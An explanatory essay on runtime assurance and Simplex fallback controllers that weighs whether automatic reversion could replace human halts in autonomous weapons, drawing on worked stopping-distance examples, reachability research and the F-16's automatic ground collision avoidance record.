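# Runtime assurance and verified fallback controllers as alternatives to human halts in weapons

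## What is runtime assurance, and what does a human halt do?

Runtime assurance keeps a machine within its safety limits while it runs. A separate component monitors the machine's state and overrides the main controller when it is about to break a limit. Engineers use the method when a controller is too complicated to prove safe beforehand. The best-known example in service is a system on the F-16 fighter that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Weapons that choose their own targets pose the same engineering problem, but they can also be safeguarded by a human halt, which stops the weapon until a person decides that it may continue. Whether runtime assurance can replace the halt or only supplement it depends on what each one does.

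### Why testing and proof fall short

A controller turns sensor readings into commands. In ordinary control software, engineers write the rules for doing this. A learned controller is produced by machine learning, usually as a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that such networks outperform humans on specific tasks in image classification, object detection and control, but are inherently untrustworthy. A network can produce a wrong output when the input contains a kind of object missing from the training data, or when someone has deliberately altered the input too slightly for a person to notice, and it may assign high confidence to the mistake. Its timing is also unreliable, because designers tune the hardware and software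 that run it for average speed rather than for the worst case.

Longer testing is not a practical way to show that life-critical software is reliable enough, as Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure would then take, on average, about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies in parallel, and one failure is far too few for good statistics. Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. For one experimental program, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take 42 years, even with testing at a thousand times the normal speed.

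Commercial aviation uses targets like these, reserving the label "extremely improbable" for failures at about one in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Butler and Finelli were writing about software in general, but the testing they calculated is harder to complete for a learned controller, because a retrained network is in effect a new program and the count of test hours starts again.

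*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which gives evidence about a finite set of runs, from verification, which reasons about all the behaviors a system could show, which may be infinitely many. A component is verified when someone has shown, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that it meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Even a flawless proof doesn't show that the requirement was well chosen, so Hobbs and colleagues separate verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?").

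Proofs about neural networks are possible but narrow in scope. Researchers run a yearly competition for tools that attempt them. In one kind of problem, the tool is given a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a single image and a threshold. The tool must prove that no alteration of the image within the threshold changes the network's answer, or find an alteration that does. After seven rounds, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem".

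Researchers have verified some learned networks. Zheng and colleagues point to proofs about networks of the size that engineers use for control and perception, including learned emergency-braking controllers verified together with a model of the vehicle. Very large networks working in an open-ended world are hard to verify, partly because of their size and partly because their safety requirements are hard to state formally. Those requirements concern pedestrians, distances and rights of way, but the network's inputs are pixels, and nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in pixels.

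### The three parts

Runtime assurance verifies the part of the system that can override the learned controller, not the learned controller itself. Anti-lock brakes, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) mention in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, work similarly. The driver normally decides how hard the car brakes. When the wheels start to skid, the car pumps the brakes by itself until the tires grip again, and then the pedal works as before. The driver, like the learned controller, does not need to be verified for this to work.

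The driver in this example is the primary controller, the high-performance controller that is normally in charge. In other machines, the primary controller is ordinary software or a learned controller. The skid detection is the monitor, which checks the system's state and determines when to switch controllers. The pumping routine is the fallback controller, a simple controller that takes over to keep the system safe or make it safe. A fallback controller usually performs worse than the primary one, but designers accept that because they want it to be small enough to verify.

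A Simplex architecture is a form of runtime assurance that switches from an unverified primary controller to a verified fallback. Runtime assurance also includes filters that adjust the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires, without handing over control. In automatic reversion, the machine switches to its fallback controller without a human decision. The switch back can also be automatic. In a design that Nesti and colleagues built and tried on a pendulum and a small rover, the monitor reconnects the neural network once its conditions for safe operation hold again.

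Runtime assurance is attractive because it saves work. According to Hobbs and colleagues, proving safety gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the proof when they change that controller. This is nearly all of the appeal for learned components, which developers update far too often to recertify the whole system each time. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the same benefit but adds that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had stated precisely when it holds, and that it does not hold under one widely used way of certifying such systems. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system, but engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

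### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The Simplex architecture began as a way to change the software in a plant that has to keep running. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute first developed it for feedback control and radar systems. Their 1995 report describes a factory that refused a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had brought the process down.

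The usual protection, having several computers vote on each output, did not help here. Sha and colleagues called the difficulty the upgrade paradox. If engineers install new software on a minority of the computers, the others outvote it and the upgrade has no effect, but if they install it on a majority, a bug in it makes the system fail. Simplex avoids this problem by letting the new software run the plant while the plant's behavior stays within set limits, with a trusted controller ready to take over if it doesn't. To demonstrate this, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod standing upright on a moving cart, and invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it ran. They could insert any bug they liked, and the control either improved or stayed the same.

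In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the idea to a semiconductor manufacturing process. The same four researchers described it again that August in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*. Three years later, in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) set out the general principle and challenged the common belief that building software in several different versions makes it robust.

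Sha's counterargument is partly arithmetic. Foo's seminar slides on the article, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the model as R = e^(−kCt/E), where R is the chance that a program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant. Suppose one team with the whole budget produces a program with R = 0.9. If three teams split the budget equally, each program gets a third of the effort and its reliability drops to 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the three programs then vote, the chance that at least two are right is about 0.82, which is still lower than the single program's 0.9. Even this calculation favors voting, because it assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli had argued that no practical experiment could establish such independence at the reliability levels that matter. Sha concluded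 that robustness depends less on the number of different versions than on having one simple, reliable component that can look after the critical functions.

Sha's favorite illustration, from a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, pairs a fast sorting program that nobody can verify with a slow one that has been verified. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually quick.

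With a physical machine, there may be no way to tell whether a given steering command is "correct". Sha uses an easier test, in which the system rejects any command that would leave the machine in a condition from which the simple controller couldn't keep it stable. He saw the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller developed for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. By then, Foo's slides had already listed neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that belong on the high-performance side of a Simplex system.

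### The three jobs of a human halt

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A human halt is a stop that lasts until a human has reviewed the situation and decided whether to continue. An operator or an automated monitor can start a human halt, but only a human can end it. Re-authorization is the decision that allows the halted weapon to resume.

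Suppose that an armed drone is patrolling an area for military vehicles and its software begins to classify farm trucks as targets. A human halt does three separate jobs here:

- It stops the action, so that no truck is hit in the meantime.
- It gives somebody the time to find out what went wrong. The cause might be a dirty lens, a bad software update, an enemy decoy, or an order that described the targets badly in the first place.
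- It makes an identifiable person take responsibility for resuming. If the drone does hit a farm truck after the restart, there is a decision to examine and someone who made it.

The following sections test automatic reversion against each of these jobs. It will probably do some better than others, because engineers designed it for stopping and not for diagnosis. In the pendulum system described in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw 2008), the complex controller is in charge whenever the rod is well within its stable range, and the simple controller is in charge otherwise. A program that nearly dropped the rod therefore gets control back as soon as the rod is steady, with the same bug still in it. This hardly matters for a pendulum, because the simple controller can catch the rod again. But the drone's software would go back to work still mistaking farm trucks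 for military ones. Crenshaw also points out that a system can be robust only against the faults its developers anticipated. An inquiry after a stop is one way people learn about the others.

Responsibility is harder to place. One could argue that the commander who activated the drone, or the engineers who wrote its conditions for resuming, accepted responsibility in advance for whatever those conditions allow. That seems reasonable for faults they foresaw, but much less clearly so for unforeseen faults, where the person who assesses the situation after the stop knows something that no one knew at launch.

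Automatic reversion would *replace* the human halt if rules written beforehand, rather than a human, determined whether the weapon continued after a stop. It would *complement* the human halt if the machine stopped the weapon and a human decided whether to resume. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. For instance, the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons accepts ending an engagement as an alternative to asking an operator before continuing it. A weapon that permanently ends its engagement needs no re-authorization, but someone still has to find out what went wrong before launching another.

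## How does the monitor decide when to switch?

An automatic stop is useful only if it comes early enough. A fast-moving car that begins to brake one meter from a wall will hit it, even if engineers have verified the brakes. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback controller while the machine is still within its limits, and it needs a rule for how far ahead of the danger to act. Switching when there is no danger is a false alarm, which needlessly takes working time from the primary controller, while failing to switch when there is danger is a missed detection.

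### Within the limits now, and able to stay there

Engineers describe a machine by its state, a list of numbers such as its position, speed and heading. The constraint set contains every state in which the machine is within all its safety limits at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude that must stay at least 30 meters apart. The constraint set here contains every combination of positions and speeds in which the gap is 30 meters or more.

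Each limit is written as a function φ of the state x that is zero or positive when the machine is within the limit. For the two aircraft, φ(x) is the gap minus 30. The constraint set C is {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every limit i}.

A machine can be inside the constraint set and still be unable to avoid leaving it seconds later. The aircraft may be 31 meters apart, for example, while the one behind is closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time. Brakes, engines and control surfaces have limited power, so a machine needs time and distance to change speed or direction.

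The safe set S is the part of the constraint set C from which the fallback controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. The fallback controller keeps any state x that starts in S inside S, a property mathematicians call forward invariance. In symbols, S is a safe set if S ⊆ C and, under the fallback controller, x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.

A safe set is specific to one controller. A fallback that brakes gently has a smaller safe set than one that brakes hard, so when the machine is outside one fallback's safe set, a stronger fallback might still keep it safe. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the machine's actual brakes and engine, so no controller can keep the machine safe once it is outside the kernel.

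### A vehicle and a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Suppose it can speed up or slow down by at most 1 m/s². Braking from speed v to a standstill then takes v seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so the vehicle covers v²/2 meters. It is safe at distance d from the wall only if v²/2 ≤ d, or v² ≤ 2d. Full braking is the best option here, so this safe set is also the viability kernel.

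At 9.5 m/s (about 34 km/h), the vehicle needs 9.5²/2 = 45.1 meters to stop. If it is 44 meters from the wall, it is more than four seconds from impact, but even with full braking it will hit it at 1.5 m/s.

The figure of 45.1 meters assumes that braking starts at once. In practice the monitor checks the state at intervals, and between checks an unverified primary controller could, at worst, accelerate at 1 m/s². In a delay of T seconds, the vehicle would then cover vT + T²/2 meters and reach a speed of v + T. It would need another (v + T)²/2 meters to stop. The table gives the result for a monitor that decides every half second and for one that must wait ten seconds for a human before braking.

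| Delay before braking | Speed when braking starts | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 m/s | 0 m | 9.5²/2 = 45.1 m | 45.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 m/s | 9.5 × 0.5 + 0.5²/2 = 4.9 m | 10²/2 = 50 m | 54.9 m |
| 10 s | 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 m/s | 9.5 × 10 + 10²/2 = 145 m | 19.5²/2 = 190.1 m | 335.1 m |

The automatic monitor must therefore switch by 54.9 meters, and the one that consults a human must do so by 335 meters. Much of that difference comes from assuming worst-case behavior by the primary controller. If the controller held its speed for the ten seconds, 140 meters would be enough, but nobody has verified that it will.

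The ten seconds add to the stopping distance only because the vehicle keeps driving while the human decides. If the monitor brakes first and the human decides afterward, 54.9 meters is enough however long the decision takes. So a human halt can take effect quickly if a machine starts it and the human ends it. This requires the vehicle to have somewhere safe to wait, which a car in front of a wall has but a weapon may not.

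### Two ways to know the safe set

Most machines need a more complicated switching rule than the one-line answer to the wall problem. Engineers can compute a safe set in advance, or the monitor can test individual states by simulation as the machine runs.

To compute a safe set in advance, engineers look for a region that the system provably never leaves under the fallback controller. A common tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that never rises under that controller. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a system that behaves like a weight on a damped spring. Its position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1, and its speed changes at the rate −x₁ − x₂. They use the function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². Its derivative along the motion is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is never positive, so a weight that starts with V at or below 1 stays there. All the states with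 V ≤ 1 lie within the limits, so they form a safe set.

The monitor then only has to calculate V and compare it with 1, which takes almost no time. But the set leaves out some safe states. A weight at rest at x₁ = 0.95 would swing back toward the center without breaking any limit, yet V is 1.08 there, so the monitor would switch. Precomputed sets are typically overcautious in this way, and more so as the state includes more variables. For complex machines, computing the set may not be feasible.

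With simulation, the monitor never needs a map of the whole safe set. At each check it simulates the fallback maneuver for a fixed time T, the horizon. It accepts the state if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a small region B that engineers already know to be safe. For a ground vehicle, B can be standing still at a permitted spot. An airplane can't stop in midair, so its B might be a circle that it can fly repeatedly, and a spacecraft's might be a set of safe orbits. If p(t; x) is the state after t seconds of the fallback maneuver starting from x, the safe set is

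S = {x : p(t; x) ∈ C for all t from 0 to T, and p(T; x) ∈ B}.

The end region B matters because safety has to last longer than the few seconds a simulation covers, and the fallback controller can keep the machine in B indefinitely once it gets there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews the theorem behind this. If B is forward invariant under the fallback controller, then for every horizon T, the set S contains B and lies within the constraint set, and some controller can always keep the machine in S. A longer horizon makes S larger.

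A short horizon can make the monitor reject safe speeds. Suppose the vehicle's monitor simulates five seconds of braking and B is standing still. The monitor would reject any speed above 5 m/s, even with a kilometer of empty road ahead, because a faster vehicle is still moving when the simulation ends. To accept 9.5 m/s, it has to simulate 9.5 seconds of braking.

Simulation takes more computing while the machine runs, but simulating a single path is usually feasible, and designers don't have to solve the whole problem beforehand. If a new obstacle appears or the vehicle takes on a heavier load, the monitor can update the numbers in its simulation, whereas engineers would have to recompute a precomputed set.

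Both methods depend on the model of the machine. If the vehicle's brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², it needs 56.4 meters to stop from 9.5 m/s, and a monitor set for 1 m/s² will switch too late whichever method it uses. In simulation, small errors can also grow along the path, so a longer horizon gives a larger safe set but a less reliable forecast. Engineers usually shrink the safe set by a buffer to allow for such errors. They can also combine the methods by computing a larger end region in advance so that the simulation can be shorter.

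Simulated paths also leave gaps, because the computer checks a finite number of points and the machine could in principle break a limit between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider checking points this way good enough for most practical purposes, though it isn't strictly a proof, and they note that finer steps or tighter limits can close the gaps. *SafeSpace* (2026), which combines the safe sets of several fallback controllers, assumes that safety at the sampled times is sufficient.

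### The switching rule and its proof

With a safe set in hand, the rule is short. At every check, the monitor does the following:

1. Read the machine's state x and the command u that the primary controller wants to send.
2. Predict the state x′ that the machine will have reached by the next check if it follows u.
3. If x′ is in the safe set, send u.
4. Otherwise, send the fallback controller's command.

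For a precomputed set, step 3 is a comparison such as V ≤ 1. If the set is determined by simulation instead, the monitor simulates the fallback maneuver from x′ rather than x, because the fallback controller would have to take over at x′.

Suppose the vehicle is 52 meters from the wall at 9.5 m/s, with half a second between checks. If the primary controller commands a constant speed, the vehicle will be 47.3 meters away at the next check and will need 45.1 meters to stop, so the monitor lets the command through. If the controller commands full acceleration, the vehicle will be 47.1 meters away at 10 m/s and will need 50 meters to stop, so the monitor brakes now. Because the monitor checks the actual command, it can sometimes brake later than the worst-case figure of 54.9 meters would require.

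*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a delivery robot that must stay within one meter of its planned path on a sidewalk. The paper adds a minimum time in fallback mode so that the robot doesn't flip back and forth between controllers. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the rule to machines whose next state is uncertain. Its monitor computes every state the machine could reach by the next check and accepts the command only if all of them are in the safe set.

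We can prove by induction that the rule works. Suppose the machine is in the safe set at one check. If the monitor sends the primary controller's command, the machine moves to the predicted state, which the monitor has just found to be in the safe set. If the monitor sends the fallback controller's command, the machine stays in the safe set because the set is forward invariant under that controller. Either way, the machine is in the safe set at the next check, where the same reasoning applies. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, and because the safe set lies within the constraint set, the machine never breaks a limit.

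This argument needs six premises:

- The machine starts in the safe set.
- The monitor knows the machine's true state.
- The model predicts the next state correctly, or gives a range that contains it.
- The safe set lies within the constraint set, and the fallback controller really does keep the machine inside it.
- The monitor finishes every check in time, and the machine carries out the command that it selects.
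- The machine breaks no limit between one check and the next.

None of the proof's premises is about the primary controller, so the conclusion would follow even if that controller were a neural network, a careless human or a random number generator. But every premise is a claim about a physical machine and its surroundings, and if any of them is false, the proof no longer guarantees the conclusion.

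### Real-time reachability

Reachability analysis accounts for uncertainty about where the machine is and how it will respond, which simulating a single path does not. It takes a range of possible starting states, disturbances and model errors, and computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach within a given time. If that set contains no forbidden state, the machine is safe for that period under any conditions within those ranges.

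The exact set of states the system could reach is usually impossible to compute, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. The resulting errors are false alarms. Because the calculation takes a lot of computing, engineers traditionally did it during design. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) combined computation in advance with a fast calculation during operation and proved that this method stays safe. On an inverted pendulum, it gave the primary controller a usable region 227% larger than an earlier method did.

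Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, ran a version of this algorithm on a one-tenth-scale race car. The car chose a steering command 20 times a second. Each time, the monitor had 25 milliseconds to compute where the car could be over the next second if it kept following that command. It represented the possible positions as a chain of boxes and checked whether any overlapped the track walls, obstacles or the predicted positions of other cars. It started with a few coarse boxes and, while time remained, repeated the calculation with steps half as long, which made the boxes fit more tightly and removed some false alarms.

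The calculation was fast enough, averaging about 10 milliseconds on the car's own computer and missing at most 0.03% of its deadlines there. On a laptop running the simulator, it missed nearly 3%. Neither computer had an operating system that guarantees timing, so misses were possible, but the proof requires every check to finish. In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, a short work-in-progress paper, Lübke and Schupp (2021) point out that many safety-critical machines need a firm upper limit on computing time, whereas earlier algorithms of this kind only became more precise the longer they ran.

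Musau and colleagues also counted collisions in simulation, in 60 one-minute races for each of three primary controllers. The results were mixed:

| Primary controller | Races with a collision, no monitor | Races with a collision, with monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers toward the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

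The monitor helped the two controllers that crashed often. The gap-following controller, which already avoided obstacles well, did slightly worse with the monitor, and all ten of its collisions happened at the lowest speed tested.

Two features of the design help explain why collisions remained. The researchers had not verified their fallback controller, and the monitor did not test the condition used in the proof. It checked whether the primary controller's command would cause a collision within one second, but not whether the fallback controller could still prevent one after that. A car can pass this check when a collision is already unavoidable, as with the vehicle 44 meters from the wall. Lengthening the look-ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the fallback controller then had to drive much more of the time.

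The same study measured how uncertainty reduced the neural network's time in control. With an exact model and perfect knowledge of the car's position, the network was in charge 80% of the time. That fell to 38% when the monitor had to allow for errors of up to 45% in the model's parameters, and to below 2% when the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors. A monitor that allows for everything that might go wrong can therefore replace the primary controller almost entirely, leaving little reason to install the neural network.

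### Enlarging the safe set during operation

Much recent work tries to recover this lost operating time without weakening the guarantee. Maderbacher and colleagues have the monitor prove new states safe during operation, as needed. In their simplest example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, and engineers have verified the fallback controller only for values from −1 to 2. When the primary controller commands a move to 4, the software checks whether the fallback controller could keep the quantity within limits from there. It could, so the software adds 4 to the verified region. A move to 6 fails the check because the fallback controller would let the quantity climb past 8. The software then searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the verified region, and adds it to the fallback controller as a patch. The proof still holds after each addition, because every new state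 either leads back into the old region or belongs to a new region that the fallback controller never leaves.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car on the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. Computing the first region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, each extension took less than a second, and the ordinary decision whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many new proofs, but later laps needed only about 40 each because the car mostly revisited states that the software had already checked. If a proof isn't ready in time, the fallback controller can take over and the monitor can use the result on a later lap. Patching was far slower, taking 4 hours for ten laps at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so the researchers recommend doing it in a simulator before the car drives.

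They also found that a proof shouldn't cover too large a margin around the state in question. The margin lets the proof be reused. In one test, quadrupling it cut the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803, but the fallback controller had to step in 268 times instead of 123, because proofs about larger regions failed more often.

Another approach reduces the monitor's computation at runtime by doing the hard calculations in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) computes separate safe regions for different operating conditions, and the monitor assembles the ones that fit the current situation. A single precomputed region would have to be small enough for the worst conditions the system might meet. In tests on a wheeled robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds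 at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, reuse old simulations instead. When a simulated fallback path ends safely, their method stores small regions along it, after checking that the fallback controller carries each region into the next. A later simulation can stop as soon as it reaches one of them. For the vehicle with the five-second horizon, the monitor at first accepts only speeds up to 5 m/s. Once it has stored safe states at around 4.5 m/s, it can also accept 9.5 m/s, because five seconds of braking slows the vehicle to 4.5 m/s and the stored path covers the rest of the stop. Uzun and Daş proved that the enlarged set remains forward invariant. In simulation, a quadrotor drone completed its task with a shorter look-ahead than the standard method needed.

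The fallback maneuver can also use two controllers. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses one to bring the machine to the known safe region and another to hold it there, so the first doesn't have to be good at both.

These methods all give the primary controller more freedom, but they make the monitor more complicated. The monitor is one of the parts that engineers have to trust, and Sha's original case for Simplex was that the trusted part should be simple. Comparing v² with 2d takes one line of code that anyone can inspect. A program that proves theorems about a moving car, or rewrites its fallback controller, is much harder to verify.

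## How does the F-16's ground collision avoidance system work, and what is its record?

In the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the pilot is the primary controller. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, a monitor starts the fallback controller's only maneuver, which rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up.

The system prevents accidents that the Air Force calls "controlled flight into terrain", in which an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground. The pilot may well be unconscious, because acceleration in a hard turn drains blood from the head and can cause a blackout within seconds. Other pilots lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), a reprint of an Air Force news story, reports 34 such accidents among Air Force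 F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

Engineers at the Air Force's research laboratory had a working version of the system by the early 1990s, but the program then stopped. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how it revived. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, reviewed the accident study behind the decision to stop the program and found that it counted crashes but not hours flown. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

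### From map to pull-up

Shapiro, DefenceTalk and Air Force Magazine describe the same sequence:

1. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights.
2. In flight, the software takes the aircraft's position from GPS and from the inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's motion with onboard sensors. It scans the map ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
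3. The software continually predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
4. As the danger grows, arrowheads converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds.
5. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot takes over. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, so that the pilot feels five times as heavy as normal.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.

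Unlike the race car's monitor, the fifth step tests whether the fallback controller can still prevent the crash.

Auto GCAS triggers a recovery based on time rather than a fixed minimum altitude. A fixed altitude would be simpler to program, but one that leaves plenty of room in a shallow descent is too low in a steep, fast dive. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-22 program kept the automatic recovery maneuvers but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude.

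The evidence that the system works comes from flight tests. Shapiro reports 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures by the fall of 2010. DefenceTalk gives more than 2,000 recoveries for what seems to be the same program. If we treat the 1,670 pull-ups as independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560. That falls far short of commercial aviation's one-in-a-billion targets, but the system doesn't need to be that reliable because it matters only when a pilot is already about to crash. Saving all but one in 560 of those pilots would be an excellent result.

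An unnecessary pull-up is a different kind of failure because it could happen at any moment of any flight, even one on which the pilot was never in danger.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

Shapiro lists three requirements for the system, in order of priority:

- Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation.
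- Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, maneuver in combat and hold close formation.
- Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose, preventing ground collisions, comes last in the order. Taken literally, the order means the system must not attempt a pull-up beyond the aircraft's limits, even if nothing else would clear a ridge. It also means designers accept some missed detections to avoid false alarms.

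Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had put six manual warning systems on the F-16 and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot. Many warnings came so early that they annoyed pilots in full control, and some pilots ignored them or switched them off. Pilots can also switch off Auto GCAS or end a recovery at any time, so it protects only those who are willing to leave it on.

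The designers therefore needed to know how late a competent pilot would pull up unaided. Test pilots flew toward the ground at many dive and bank angles, and Burns's team found that the pilots did not want their "available reaction time" to fall below about 1.5 seconds. The team set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remained. A pilot in control normally pulls up at least 0.7 seconds before the system would act, so the two rarely conflict.

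The figures make sense only as the time left before a recovery has to begin, although Air Force Magazine describes the 1.5 seconds as time to impact. According to the F-16's dive-recovery chart, cited in the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2020 crash in Michigan, an aircraft descending at 45 degrees and 550 knots loses about 2,000 feet in a 7 g pull-up and 3,500 to 4,000 feet in a 4 g one. It is falling at roughly 660 feet per second, so even the 7 g pull-up has to start about three seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. An automatic pull-up that began 0.8 seconds before impact would be far too late.

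This way of avoiding false alarms depends on knowing how the primary controller behaves. Auto GCAS can pull up in time whoever is flying, but it avoids unnecessary interventions only because its timing is based on measurements of when pilots pull up. The 1.5-second figure would not carry over to a learned controller, which might routinely fly closer to the ground than any human would.

A pilot who is conscious during an automatic recovery can pull harder than the autopilot does. The first pilot the system saved, during a steep strafing attack in November 2014, pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic maneuver would have alone. DefenceTalk also describes a Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a disoriented pilot start an automatic recovery manually, so either the monitor or the pilot can activate the fallback controller.

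The evidence that pilots accept Auto GCAS is mostly anecdotal. For example, the second pilot it saved, who had known the pilots killed in the two most recent F-16 accidents, wrote a letter of thanks. Air Force Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that after the software entered service, the squadron that had tested it was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

### Over Arizona, May 2016

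In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots over the Arizona desert. The turn became a dive. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

As the student passed 12,500 feet, his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover", "two" being the student's place in the formation. He repeated it at 11,000 feet, when a recorded voice in the student's cockpit was also warning about the altitude, and shouted it at 9,000 feet. At about that moment Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro gives the lowest altitude as just under 4,400 feet. Both figures may be right, because the desert floor there is well above sea level.

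The instructor had recognized the danger at least 3,500 feet before the system acted, or about four seconds earlier at the average speed of the fall. But he could only talk to a pilot who couldn't hear him. A human who supervises a weapon likewise needs a working control as well as good judgment.

At first he also could not tell whether the system had pulled the aircraft up or the student had woken in time. The system had prevented the crash, but he and his colleagues had to work out what had happened from the head-up display recording after the flight. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account, adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

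### The record since 2014

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on Block 40 and Block 50 F-16s in September 2014, and more than 600 aircraft had it by 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

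Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved differ, mainly because they date from different years. Defence Blog reproduced a count that Lockheed Martin posted in May 2020. The most recent comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, announcing a contract to install the system on Israel's F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

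| Date of count | Aircraft | Pilots | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 4 | Shapiro |
| May 2020 | 9 | 10 | Lockheed Martin, in Defence Blog |
| After a save in July 2020 | 10 | 11 | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Undated, online in December 2025 | 11 | 12 | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Undated | 12 | 13 | Lockheed Martin |
| 2 December 2026 | 12 | At least 13 | Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, in NEWSru.co.il |

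The latest count from the US government is therefore 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and the manufacturer's is one higher on both.

The number of pilots saved probably overstates the number of deaths prevented. The 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 killed 24 people, or about 0.7 per accident, so not every crash was fatal. The Air Force forecast that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service, which is almost the same ratio. The counts of saves, however, treat every pilot aboard as a life saved. At the older ratio, saving 12 aircraft would correspond to saving eight or nine lives rather than 13. That is still a very good result for what Burns called "purely a software update" on the newer F-16s.

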